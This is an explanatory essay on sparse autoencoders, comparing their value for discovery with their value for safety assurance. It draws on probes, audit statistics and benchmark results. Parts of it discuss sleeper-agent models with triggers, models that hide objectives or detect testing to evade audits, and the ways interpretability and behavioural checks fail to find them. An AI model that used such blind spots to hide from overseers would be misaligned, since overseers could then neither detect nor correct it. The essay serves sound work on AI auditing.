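# Discovery and assurance as different standards for judging interpretability tools

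## Sparse autoencoders and the question their uneven adoption raises

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, as distinct from what the network produces. Researchers sometimes use its tools to suggest patterns inside a model that nobody had thought to look for, which other methods can then confirm or refute. They also use them to seek evidence that a model contains nothing dangerous. A tool could serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

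That possibility matters most for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls SAEs a standard tool, but one with systematic failure modes.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers often call a single position in this list a neuron. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space.

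An obvious way to interpret a model is to work out what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond only to curves, but it rarely works in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the problem with a single neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

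The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Here, a concept is a property that a person can describe in words and that an input may or may not have. On this account, each concept has its own direction in the activation space, and these directions are nearly at right angles to one another. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one concept makes others look faintly present too. This interference is low if most concepts are absent from most inputs, because they then seldom occur together. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the concepts active on one input are far fewer than the neurons, which are far fewer than the stored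 concepts, which are far fewer than their possible combinations.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network trained to store five properties of an artificial input, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so each neuron in that network responded to several properties.

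Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own, and that methods like SAEs can find readable features where there is no superposition. They also treat the idea that concepts are straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. SAEs therefore rely on assumptions about how models store information, and finding readable features does not prove those assumptions correct.

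### How a sparse autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a sparse autoencoder, whose middle layer can be wider than the input, often many times wider, but can have only a few nonzero values at once. The design reflects the idea that a large body of text involves a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence involves very few.

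Each position in that middle layer is a feature. A feature has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies with the input. It "fires" on an input when its strength is above zero. The set of features an SAE learns is called its dictionary.

The network has two parts. The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In symbols, with *x* for the activation, *z* for the list of strengths and *x̂* for the reconstruction:

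z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. The offsets *b* and *c* are also learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Training needs no labels. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the activations, and adjust the SAE's weights step by step to reduce a loss. Part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. Something must also keep the number of active features small, and there are two common ways to do it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set them side by side. The older way adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths:

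L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The researchers choose λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features. The newer way changes the encoder so that it keeps only the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the reconstruction error as the whole of the loss:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), L = ‖x − x̂‖²

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model with three neurons processes a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, and its activation is (3.1, 2.9, 4.0). The dictionary has five features, more than there are neurons, and both offsets are zero.

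| Feature | Direction | Encoder's score | Strength with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| San Francisco | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Tourism | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| French text | (0, 1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, 0, 1) | −1.1 | 0 |

The decoder computes 3.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 5.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 3.0, 4.0), which is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.02. The autoencoder has replaced three numbers that a reader couldn't interpret with two labelled ones, "bridges, 3.0; San Francisco, 5.0".

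In the same example, adding tourism at 0.1 would cut the error from 0.02 to 0.002, but with λ at 0.5 it would raise the penalty by 0.05, so the loss is lower without it. The penalty also weakens features that belong in the sum. Lowering bridges from 3.0 to 2.9 adds 0.03 to the error but takes 0.05 off the penalty, so training favours a strength that is too low. Researchers call this shrinkage, and the top-*k* rule avoids it. The rule also sets the maximum number of active features directly, whereas λ has to be tuned by trial and error.

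The penalty applies to the strengths of active features rather than their number because the number changes only in whole steps, which gives no guidance to a training method that works by small adjustments. With a penalty on strengths, however, an SAE could lower its loss without becoming any sparser by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Fixing the length of the directions prevents this.

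Real dictionaries are very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them fired on a given token. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4.

The reconstructions are imperfect at this scale too. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their reconstructions, its predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions were missing some of the information GPT-4 uses.

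### How features get their names

An SAE's features are numbered directions, which people label after training. The simplest way to label a feature is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. For example, feature 31,164,353 in Claude 3 Sonnet fired most strongly on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and references to it, so researchers named it after the bridge.

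There are millions of features, too many for people to name by hand, so language models do most of the naming. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that runs an SAE over a sample of 10 million tokens and records where each feature fires. For each feature, the pipeline shows a language model 40 short excerpts with the firing tokens marked and asks for a description. It then scores the description by giving it to a model with fresh excerpts and testing whether the model can tell which ones make the feature fire. The paper puts the cost of describing a million features at about $200.

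The choice of excerpts affects how a feature is described. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly tends to produce specific descriptions that don't fit its weaker activations, while sampling evenly across activation strengths can produce descriptions too broad to mean much. Scoring can also favor descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" scored well because the scoring method mostly rewarded identifying cases where the feature fires and did little to penalize false positives.

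In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) try to label features more accurately by having an AI agent propose several rival descriptions and write prompts to test them. They report better descriptions than a single attempt gives. Researchers can also turn up a feature's strength and watch the output, which helps when the feature relates more to what the model is about to write than to what it has just read. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature that made a model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it. With any of these methods, the label is still a hypothesis about the feature, and it can be wrong even when the feature itself is sound.

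### Probes

A probe works in the opposite order. The researcher first chooses a concept, then collects and labels examples that have it and examples that lack it. The researcher runs the model on these examples and trains a simple classifier on the resulting activations to tell the two groups apart. The most common kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and applies a cut-off. Like an SAE feature, it corresponds to a direction in activation space, but the labels determine that direction, and the researcher knows from the start what it is supposed to mean.

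A probe can work even when its labelled examples are only loosely related to the behaviour of interest. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The experimenters built a probe from pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. No example contained the trigger, yet the probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The experimenters say the planted behaviour was unusually easy to detect in the activations, so the result may overstate how well probes work in general.

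A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. Nor does a failed probe show that the concept is absent, since the model may store it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, so researchers commonly use them as a baseline for SAEs, a simpler method tested on the same task for comparison.

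### Discovery and assurance

Discovery means using a tool to suggest findings that researchers then test by independent means. For example, if a feature fires on the same short stretch of many proteins, biologists can check whether it marks an uncatalogued motif (a recurring sequence pattern). Assurance means using a tool to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous property. An auditor might search a model's features for a hidden objective, find none, and cite this as evidence that the model has none.

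The protein example comes from *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), which trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. *InterPLM* compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched a known biological concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The same check on a model with scrambled weights found no matching features, which suggests that the matches reflect something ESM-2 had learned. Other features were coherent but matched no existing annotation, and *InterPLM* proposes some of these as potentially new motifs. Such a candidate is useful if later checks confirm it, even if the SAE missed many other motifs. The auditor's case is different because the evidence there is that a search found nothing.

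In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", after SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They said that SAEs would stay in the team's toolkit but were unlikely to transform the field. Research groups in biology and computer vision still went on adopting SAEs. These groups may have judged the tool by a different standard, because they wanted suggestions they could test and didn't need to prove that anything was absent. They may also not have run comparisons as demanding as DeepMind's yet.

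## The view that discovery and assurance need different things from a tool

If biologists and safety researchers do judge SAEs by different standards, the reason may be that they make different kinds of claims. One good test can confirm a biologist's claim that a new protein motif exists, whereas a safety researcher's claim that a model has no hidden objective can be false because the tool missed a single thing. On this view, a tool that regularly misses things can be excellent for biologists even if it is close to useless for safety researchers.

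The parts of this argument come from different writers, most of whom were addressing other questions. The part about discovery comes from Peng and colleagues' paper on when SAEs are worth using. The part about absence goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that a complete list of a model's features would support claims about what the model will never do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain why a clean test record cannot establish that a hidden property is absent. They discuss tests of a model's outputs, so applying their reasoning to SAEs is an extension of it. They themselves want auditors to have more evidence from inside models.

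### Two kinds of error

A feature can fire when its concept is absent or fail to fire when its concept is present, and it can make either error without the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that fires on apostrophes and almost nothing else. It doesn't fire on all apostrophes, because other features in the same dictionary respond to the ones in "they'll" and "don't". A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that the text contains an apostrophe when the feature fires, but learns much less when it doesn't.

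*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, makes a similar distinction for whole dictionaries. Anthropic measured specificity, the probability that a concept is relevant given that its feature fires. The response discusses a different probability, that the SAE finds a feature given that the feature is important. Someone looking for leads depends mainly on specificity, while an auditor depends on the second probability, and a high value for one doesn't imply a high value for the other.

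In a rough check, the response's author took 22 safety-relevant features that Anthropic had listed from a dictionary of one million and looked for related ones in the dictionary of 34 million. The author found related features for 7 of them and none for the other 15. This is one reader's count, and judging whether two features are related takes some guesswork. If it is even roughly right, an auditor who had only the larger dictionary would have missed things that the smaller one contained. For someone looking for leads, the same mismatch can be useful, because a second dictionary offers new candidates to test.

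### Twenty candidates and a test

Suppose researchers use an SAE to suggest which properties of news headlines attract readers, and one of its features seems to mark headlines about protests. Even if the feature misses many such headlines, the researchers can collect headlines about protests by other means and check whether they draw more readers. Peng and colleagues argue that discovery can tolerate unreliable features because researchers can test the hypotheses those features suggest. When researchers instead use the feature itself to detect a concept or steer a model, there is no later test to catch its errors.

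An illustrative calculation shows how much a test protects against false findings. Suppose an SAE produces 20 candidate findings, of which 6 are true, and the test confirms 80 percent of true candidates (its power) and 5 percent of false ones (its false-positive rate). On average, it confirms 6 × 0.80 = 4.8 true candidates and 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 false ones. About 13 percent of the 5.5 confirmed findings are therefore false, compared with 70 percent of the original candidates.

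Now suppose a second SAE has half the coverage, meaning its dictionary has features for half as many of the model's concepts. It therefore produces half as many candidates, of the same quality. A third SAE produces 20 candidates, like the first, but only 2 are true.

| SAE | Candidates | True candidates | Confirmed on average | False share of confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 6 | 5.5 | 13% |
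| Half the coverage | 10 | 3 | 2.75 | 13% |
| Poorer candidates | 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 36% |

Halving the coverage halves the number of findings and leaves their soundness unchanged. In general, if a fraction π of the candidates are true, the false share of the confirmed findings is

0.05(1 − π) / [0.05(1 − π) + 0.80π]

The number of candidates does not appear in this formula, and neither does the number of true findings that the SAE never suggested.

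The quality of the candidates matters, as the last row shows, but researchers can make up for poor candidates with stricter testing. Repeating the test on fresh data in that case lowers the false share from 36 percent to about 3 percent, though it also loses a fifth of the true findings that passed the first time. In discovery, therefore, much of the evidence must come from the test instead of the SAE, and discovery works only where a good test exists.

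The test also has to be independent. If researchers pick features because they correlate with high readership in one set of headlines, and then test them on the same set, chance patterns will pass far more often than 5 percent of the time. A claim to have found all the properties that attract readers goes beyond discovery. It implies that no others exist, so the SAE's coverage matters again.

### Enumerative safety

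Many safety researchers most wanted to establish that problems were absent from a model. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted confidence that models would never do such things as "deliberately deceive", and that it was unclear how anyone might show this. The most promising tool they saw was the ability to list every feature in a model. They compared such a list to a universal quantifier, which means "for all" in logic. The list would let a researcher make statements about everything the model represents, including problems that nobody had thought to look for.

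Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained why such claims are hard to establish by ordinary means. Machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, but a claim like "a model will never lie" has to hold in the worst case, including on inputs unlike any that the researchers tried. Nobody can check every possible input, but a list of features is finite, so a complete list might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over". Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failing.

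The plan is now called enumerative safety. It works only if the list is complete, someone understands each feature on it correctly, and the safety of the features implies the safety of the model.

Completeness is easiest in a network where every neuron stands for one concept, because the researcher can go through the neurons. With superposition, there is no ready-made list of features to check. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a researcher who extracts features afterwards no longer knows how many to look for. The number could be enormous, because language models can produce facts about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably account for far less than one in a million tokens. Elhage and colleagues thought the dictionary of features might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the set of neurons. An SAE provides only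 an "approximate decomposition" of a model's activations, according to a 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work.

Getting the labels right is a separate problem. Even if a dictionary contains a feature for a dangerous concept, that feature could have a harmless label, and an auditor who trusted the label would miss it.

The last step is the weakest, and Elhage and colleagues conceded this in a footnote. A complete list of features would make it easy to say that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour, but that "isn't quite what we want", because a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. It would struggle to follow a spy novel without some representation of lying. They suggested the subtler claim that the features for deception play no part in particular circuits, which are groups of connected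 features that carry out a computation. To support that claim, researchers would need to know how the features interact as well as what they are. Conversely, a model might assemble a harmful plan from individually harmless features, such as ones for chemistry, prices and delivery dates.

It is uncertain how many people counted on this plan. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* says that both of these texts propose it, but doubts that any particular researcher strongly believes everything it would require. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote in the discussion after DeepMind's March 2025 announcement that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a stepping stone to enumerative safety. He thought this plan needed exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability, and that people who had relied on it were right to be disappointed, though he had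 not relied on it himself. In the same discussion, one of the announcement's authors recalled similar ambitions to find unknown problems, represent them crisply and, ideally, decompose a model completely. The author still considered finding unknown problems promising, but a weaker claim on its own. These are recollections in a comment thread, so they are better evidence of what two researchers thought than of the field's motives.

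### What a safety case asks of evidence

A claim of absence can be supported without a complete list. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so readers can judge whether the smaller claims together support the main one.

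Suppose the main claim is that a model has no hidden objective, and the evidence is that an auditor searched its features and found none. The search supports the claim only if several other things are true:

- If the model had a hidden objective, the dictionary would have a feature for it.
- The feature would fire on the inputs that the auditor examined.
- The auditor would recognise what the feature meant.
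- The inputs resembled those that the model will meet in use, including unusual and hostile ones.

All of these concern the power of the search. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish any of them, so the auditor needs separate evidence for each. In discovery, by contrast, a researcher who confirms a finding on independent data can often ignore how the SAE produced it.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is not structured in a way that connects it to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

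Seth and Sankarapu's main example is behavioural testing. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so no amount of behavioural testing can put an upper limit on the chance that the property is there. The same reasoning applies to a search through features. The search will find no problem if the model has no hidden objective, or if it has one but the dictionary has no feature for it.

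They classify behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present, because one demonstration proves it, and to set bounds on bias or robustness, but as insufficient to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They accept safety cases built on behavioural tests for properties that are of moderate consequence and break down into specific checks. They object to relying on such tests only for the most serious claims.

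### How much a clean audit changes

Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model is dangerous, and let *d* be the probability that the audit detects the danger if it is there. Assume for now that the audit never raises a false alarm. A dangerous model passes with probability 1 − d, and a safe model always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean audit is

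p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For an SAE-based search, *d* is roughly the product of coverage (here the chance that the dictionary has the relevant feature), sensitivity (the chance that the feature fires on an input that contains its concept) and the chance that the auditor recognises what the feature means. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, *d* is 0.24. Let *p* be 10 percent.

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the audit would catch 24 of them. The other 76 would pass, along with all 900 safe ones, so 76 of the 976 models that pass would be dangerous. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 7.8 percent.

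| Detection probability *d* | Probability of danger after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | 7.8% |
| 0.50 | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.2% |
| 0.91 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |

To bring the probability down to 1 percent, the audit needs a *d* of about 0.91. Because *d* is the product of three factors, each would have to be about 0.97 if they were equal. Perfecting two of them doesn't compensate for a weak third. With coverage at 0.6, the chance of danger would still be 4.3 percent even if the auditor never missed a firing or misread a feature.

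Examining more inputs solves only part of the problem. If the feature misses each relevant input independently with probability 0.2, an auditor who examines three such inputs has a more than 99 percent chance of seeing it fire at least once. That raises *d* only from 0.24 to about 0.30, because the dictionary may still lack the feature and the auditor may still fail to recognise it. If the misses are systematic, as with the apostrophe feature that never responds to "don't", extra inputs of the same kind don't help.

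Assuming no false alarms also makes the audit look better than it is. If the audit wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe models, only 810 safe models pass, and the share of passing models that are dangerous rises from 7.8 to 8.6 percent.

The same audit looks much better as a method of discovery. It found 24 dangerous models out of a hundred with no false alarms, and a laboratory could investigate and repair those 24. Whether a *d* of 0.24 is good therefore depends on whether the laboratory wants to use the audit to find dangerous models or to conclude that a model is safe when the audit raises no alarm.

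Nobody knows *d* in advance, so anyone making a safety case has to estimate it. One way is an auditing game, an experiment in which investigators try to find a flaw deliberately trained into a model. To be 95 percent confident that *d* is at least 0.91, auditors would have to find the planted flaw in 32 games out of 32, since a team with a *d* of only 0.91 would find all 32 about 5 percent of the time. The estimate would apply to a real audit only if the planted flaws were about as hard to find as natural ones.

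### The rule of three

Auditors can also run a model on many inputs and count the alarms. Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction *r* of inputs. The chance of seeing none of it in *n* independent inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when *r* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So if *n* inputs produce no alarm, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

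The bound assumes that the detector catches every occurrence. If it catches only a fraction *s* of them, alarms occur at the lower rate *rs*, and the bound becomes 3/(ns). For example, 30,000 inputs with no alarms limit the rate to 1 in 10,000 for a perfect detector, but only to 1 in 5,000 for one that catches half the cases. For a model that answers ten million requests a day, the second bound allows up to 2,000 occurrences a day. Lowering it to one in a million with the same detector would take six million inputs without an alarm. As *s* approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, so an auditor whose dictionary has no feature for the behaviour learns nothing about its rate from the absence of alarms, however many inputs are tested.

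A more serious restriction is that the bound covers only the distribution from which the auditor drew the inputs. A sleeper agent, for example, is a model that misbehaves only when a trigger appears. If the trigger is a rare phrase that never appears in ordinary text, the model never misbehaves on ordinary text. The auditor's bound is then correct, but it doesn't protect anyone from a user who knows the phrase. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they wrote that safety claims need accounts of a model that hold across the full distribution and outside it. A list of features appealed to them partly because it describes the model itself and so might not be limited by any sample of inputs. SAEs lose some of that advantage because they learn their dictionaries from a sample of text, and people name the features from samples too.

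### Combining several weak tools

A safety engineer could fairly object that this argument sets the bar too high. Aviation regulators accept evidence that the risk of a crash is low enough, without requiring proof that there is none. How low depends on the stakes and on what people already know. If the prior probability of danger is 2 percent rather than 10, *d* only has to be about 0.51 for a clean audit to lower it to 1 percent. Auditors can also use more than one tool.

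Combining tools is powerful when their failures are independent, because a dangerous model then passes only if every tool misses it, and the probabilities of missing it multiply. Three tools that each have a *d* of 0.24 all miss with probability 0.76³, or about 0.44, which lowers the 10 percent prior to 4.7 percent. Nine such tools lower it to 0.9 percent. If each tool has a *d* of 0.5, four are enough to bring it below 1 percent. On these assumptions no single tool has to be good, and an SAE that finds a quarter of the problems is worth including.

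The assumption of independence carries most of the weight, however. Suppose that 30 percent of dangerous models hide their flaw in a way that defeats every tool, and that each tool still catches 24 percent of dangerous models overall. Nine tools now reduce the probability of danger to 3.4 percent, nearly four times the earlier figure. Adding more tools can never bring it below 3.2 percent. In general, if a fraction *c* of dangerous models escapes every tool, the probability of danger after any number of clean audits is at least

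pc / (pc + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10 percent prior probability of being dangerous and none of the tools detects a problem, that probability falls to 1 percent or less only if no more than about 9 percent of dangerous models go undetected by every tool.

Such shared causes of failure are easy to find. A model that detects when it is being tested can behave well in every behavioural test, and Seth and Sankarapu note that better methods of drawing out bad behaviour do not remove this possibility. A second SAE may not help much if a concept was too rare in the training text for either SAE to learn. Using AI systems to interpret models adds another risk. Olah asked whether auditors should trust the model that helps them, and thought that many ways around this problem would make interpretability's failures more correlated with those of other safety methods. For example, if an auditor uses the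 same language model to label the features of five dictionaries, it may make the same mistake in all five.

The case for combining tools is strongest when they examine different things. Suppose behavioural tests catch every dangerous model except the 30 percent that hide from such tests, so that a model that passes still has a 3.2 percent chance of being dangerous. Adding an SAE-based search that catches 24 percent of those hidden cases lowers the chance to 2.5 percent, while more behavioural tests with the same blind spot would not lower it. Two models with identical outputs may still differ internally, and Seth and Sankarapu propose adding internal evidence to behavioural testing on similar grounds. The methods they list include linear probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations and observe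 how its output changes.

To claim that benefit in a safety case, auditors would have to show that the tools fail on different models. They cannot show this from each tool's detection rate alone. They would need to run all the tools on the same set of planted flaws and count the flaws that every tool missed.

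## The view that what matters is whether the concept is known in advance

Another possible explanation for the mixed record of SAEs is that they work better when the researcher can't name the concept before starting, regardless of whether the claim is about presence or absence. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Position*, the conference version of their 2025 paper on when SAEs are worth using. They argue that SAEs do poorly when the concept is an input to the task, as in "does this text mention dogs?", and well when it is the output, as in "which concepts predict clicks on a headline?"

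A familiar concept can still count as unknown in this sense. A researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts how often people click. The hard part is picking that concept out of a vast number of others. Peng and colleagues think SAEs have an advantage here because training produces a list of precise concepts that nobody had to propose. Once someone has named a concept, many methods besides SAEs can detect or produce it.

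The 2026 conference version keeps the distinction but claims less about known concepts. The 2025 version concluded that SAEs succeed when used to discover unknown concepts and fail when used to act on known ones. Peng and colleagues now write that SAEs may have potential with known concepts too, and they cite increasingly positive results, especially for researchers who care about cost. Their claim is now about where SAEs have the greatest advantage, so one good result with a known concept would not refute it.

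### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test with known concepts in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and recorded its activations at the last token. They trained five kinds of baseline classifier, including a linear probe, directly on these activations.

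For the SAE version, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a linear classifier on those features alone. If each feature stands for one concept, this classifier should pick up fewer chance patterns than one trained on the whole activation, and this should help most when the data are poor.

They measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAEs to the methods already available. For each dataset, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, first excluding SAE classifiers from the candidates and then including them. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

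With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder:

- They cut the training data to as few as 2 examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- They changed the test examples in eight datasets, for instance by translating them.

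On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions, although they did better on some individual datasets. On the altered test examples, they often did worse than the ordinary probe. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all.

An apparent success for SAEs also shrank against stronger baselines. On a sample of 60 datasets, SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text won 19.6 percent of the time against baselines that used only the last token. They won 8.7 percent of the time against baselines that could also use the whole text.

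These results do not show how an ideal SAE would perform. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help a classifier only a little. They also ran their main experiments at a single layer, where some of the 113 concepts may have had no feature of their own. An ordinary probe can make up for a missing feature by combining many weak signals, but a classifier limited to 16 features has fewer signals to combine.

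### AxBench

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested both concept detection and steering, or changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that expressed each concept. They also tested the detectors on hard negatives, which are texts that use related words in a different sense.

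For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on fluency, on how well it followed the instruction and on how well it included the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. The averages over the four layers include these:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
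| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe. Most of the shortfall in detection therefore came from matching concepts to the wrong features, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to automatic labels. However, word counts did almost as well as the better-chosen features, so much of the task needed little more than vocabulary. Gemma wrote the negative training examples and GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive ones, so a feature could also score well in the selection step by responding to style. This problem is more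 limited in the final test because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives.

When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, only about 1 percent of the texts contained the concept, which is closer to monitoring for something rare. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same. But they took all their concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, so AxBench does not measure the dictionary's coverage. A concept with no feature in the dictionary could enter the test only through a wrong label.

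Better matching helped with steering in a later experiment. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by comparing where they fired with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, though prompting still did better. The experiment kept only the 50 or so best matches between features and tags from each forum. It shows that some features can steer a model well, but a researcher who needs to steer toward a particular concept may not find such a feature for it.

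### Harmful requests

Google DeepMind's experiment, described in the March 2025 announcement, concerned harmful intent, a known concept that matters for safety. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise it in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model comply. They also turned some harmful texts into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

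The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples tested the classifiers on different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data.

A single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, and they also did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new kind. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE classifiers to do better than the probe on the new kind, because they thought harmful intent would be a simple combination of a few concepts such as danger and violence.

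They offer several explanations and do not choose between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have had equally good features for misleading cues, so that nothing would lead a classifier with few features to use the right ones instead.

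### What a lossy reconstruction explains

Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection results by pointing out that an SAE loses information. In the notation used earlier, *x* is the activation, *z* the list of feature strengths and *x̂* the reconstruction. Let *y* record whether the concept is present, and let I(*y*; *x*) be the mutual information, a measure of how much *x* reveals about *y*. The encoder computes *z* from *x* alone, and the decoder computes *x̂* from *z* alone, so

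I(y; x̂) ≤ I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

Neither step can add information about the concept. Any classifier that works on the features can also be used on the activations by running the encoder first, so the best possible classifier on *x* is at least as good as the best possible one on *z* or *x̂*.

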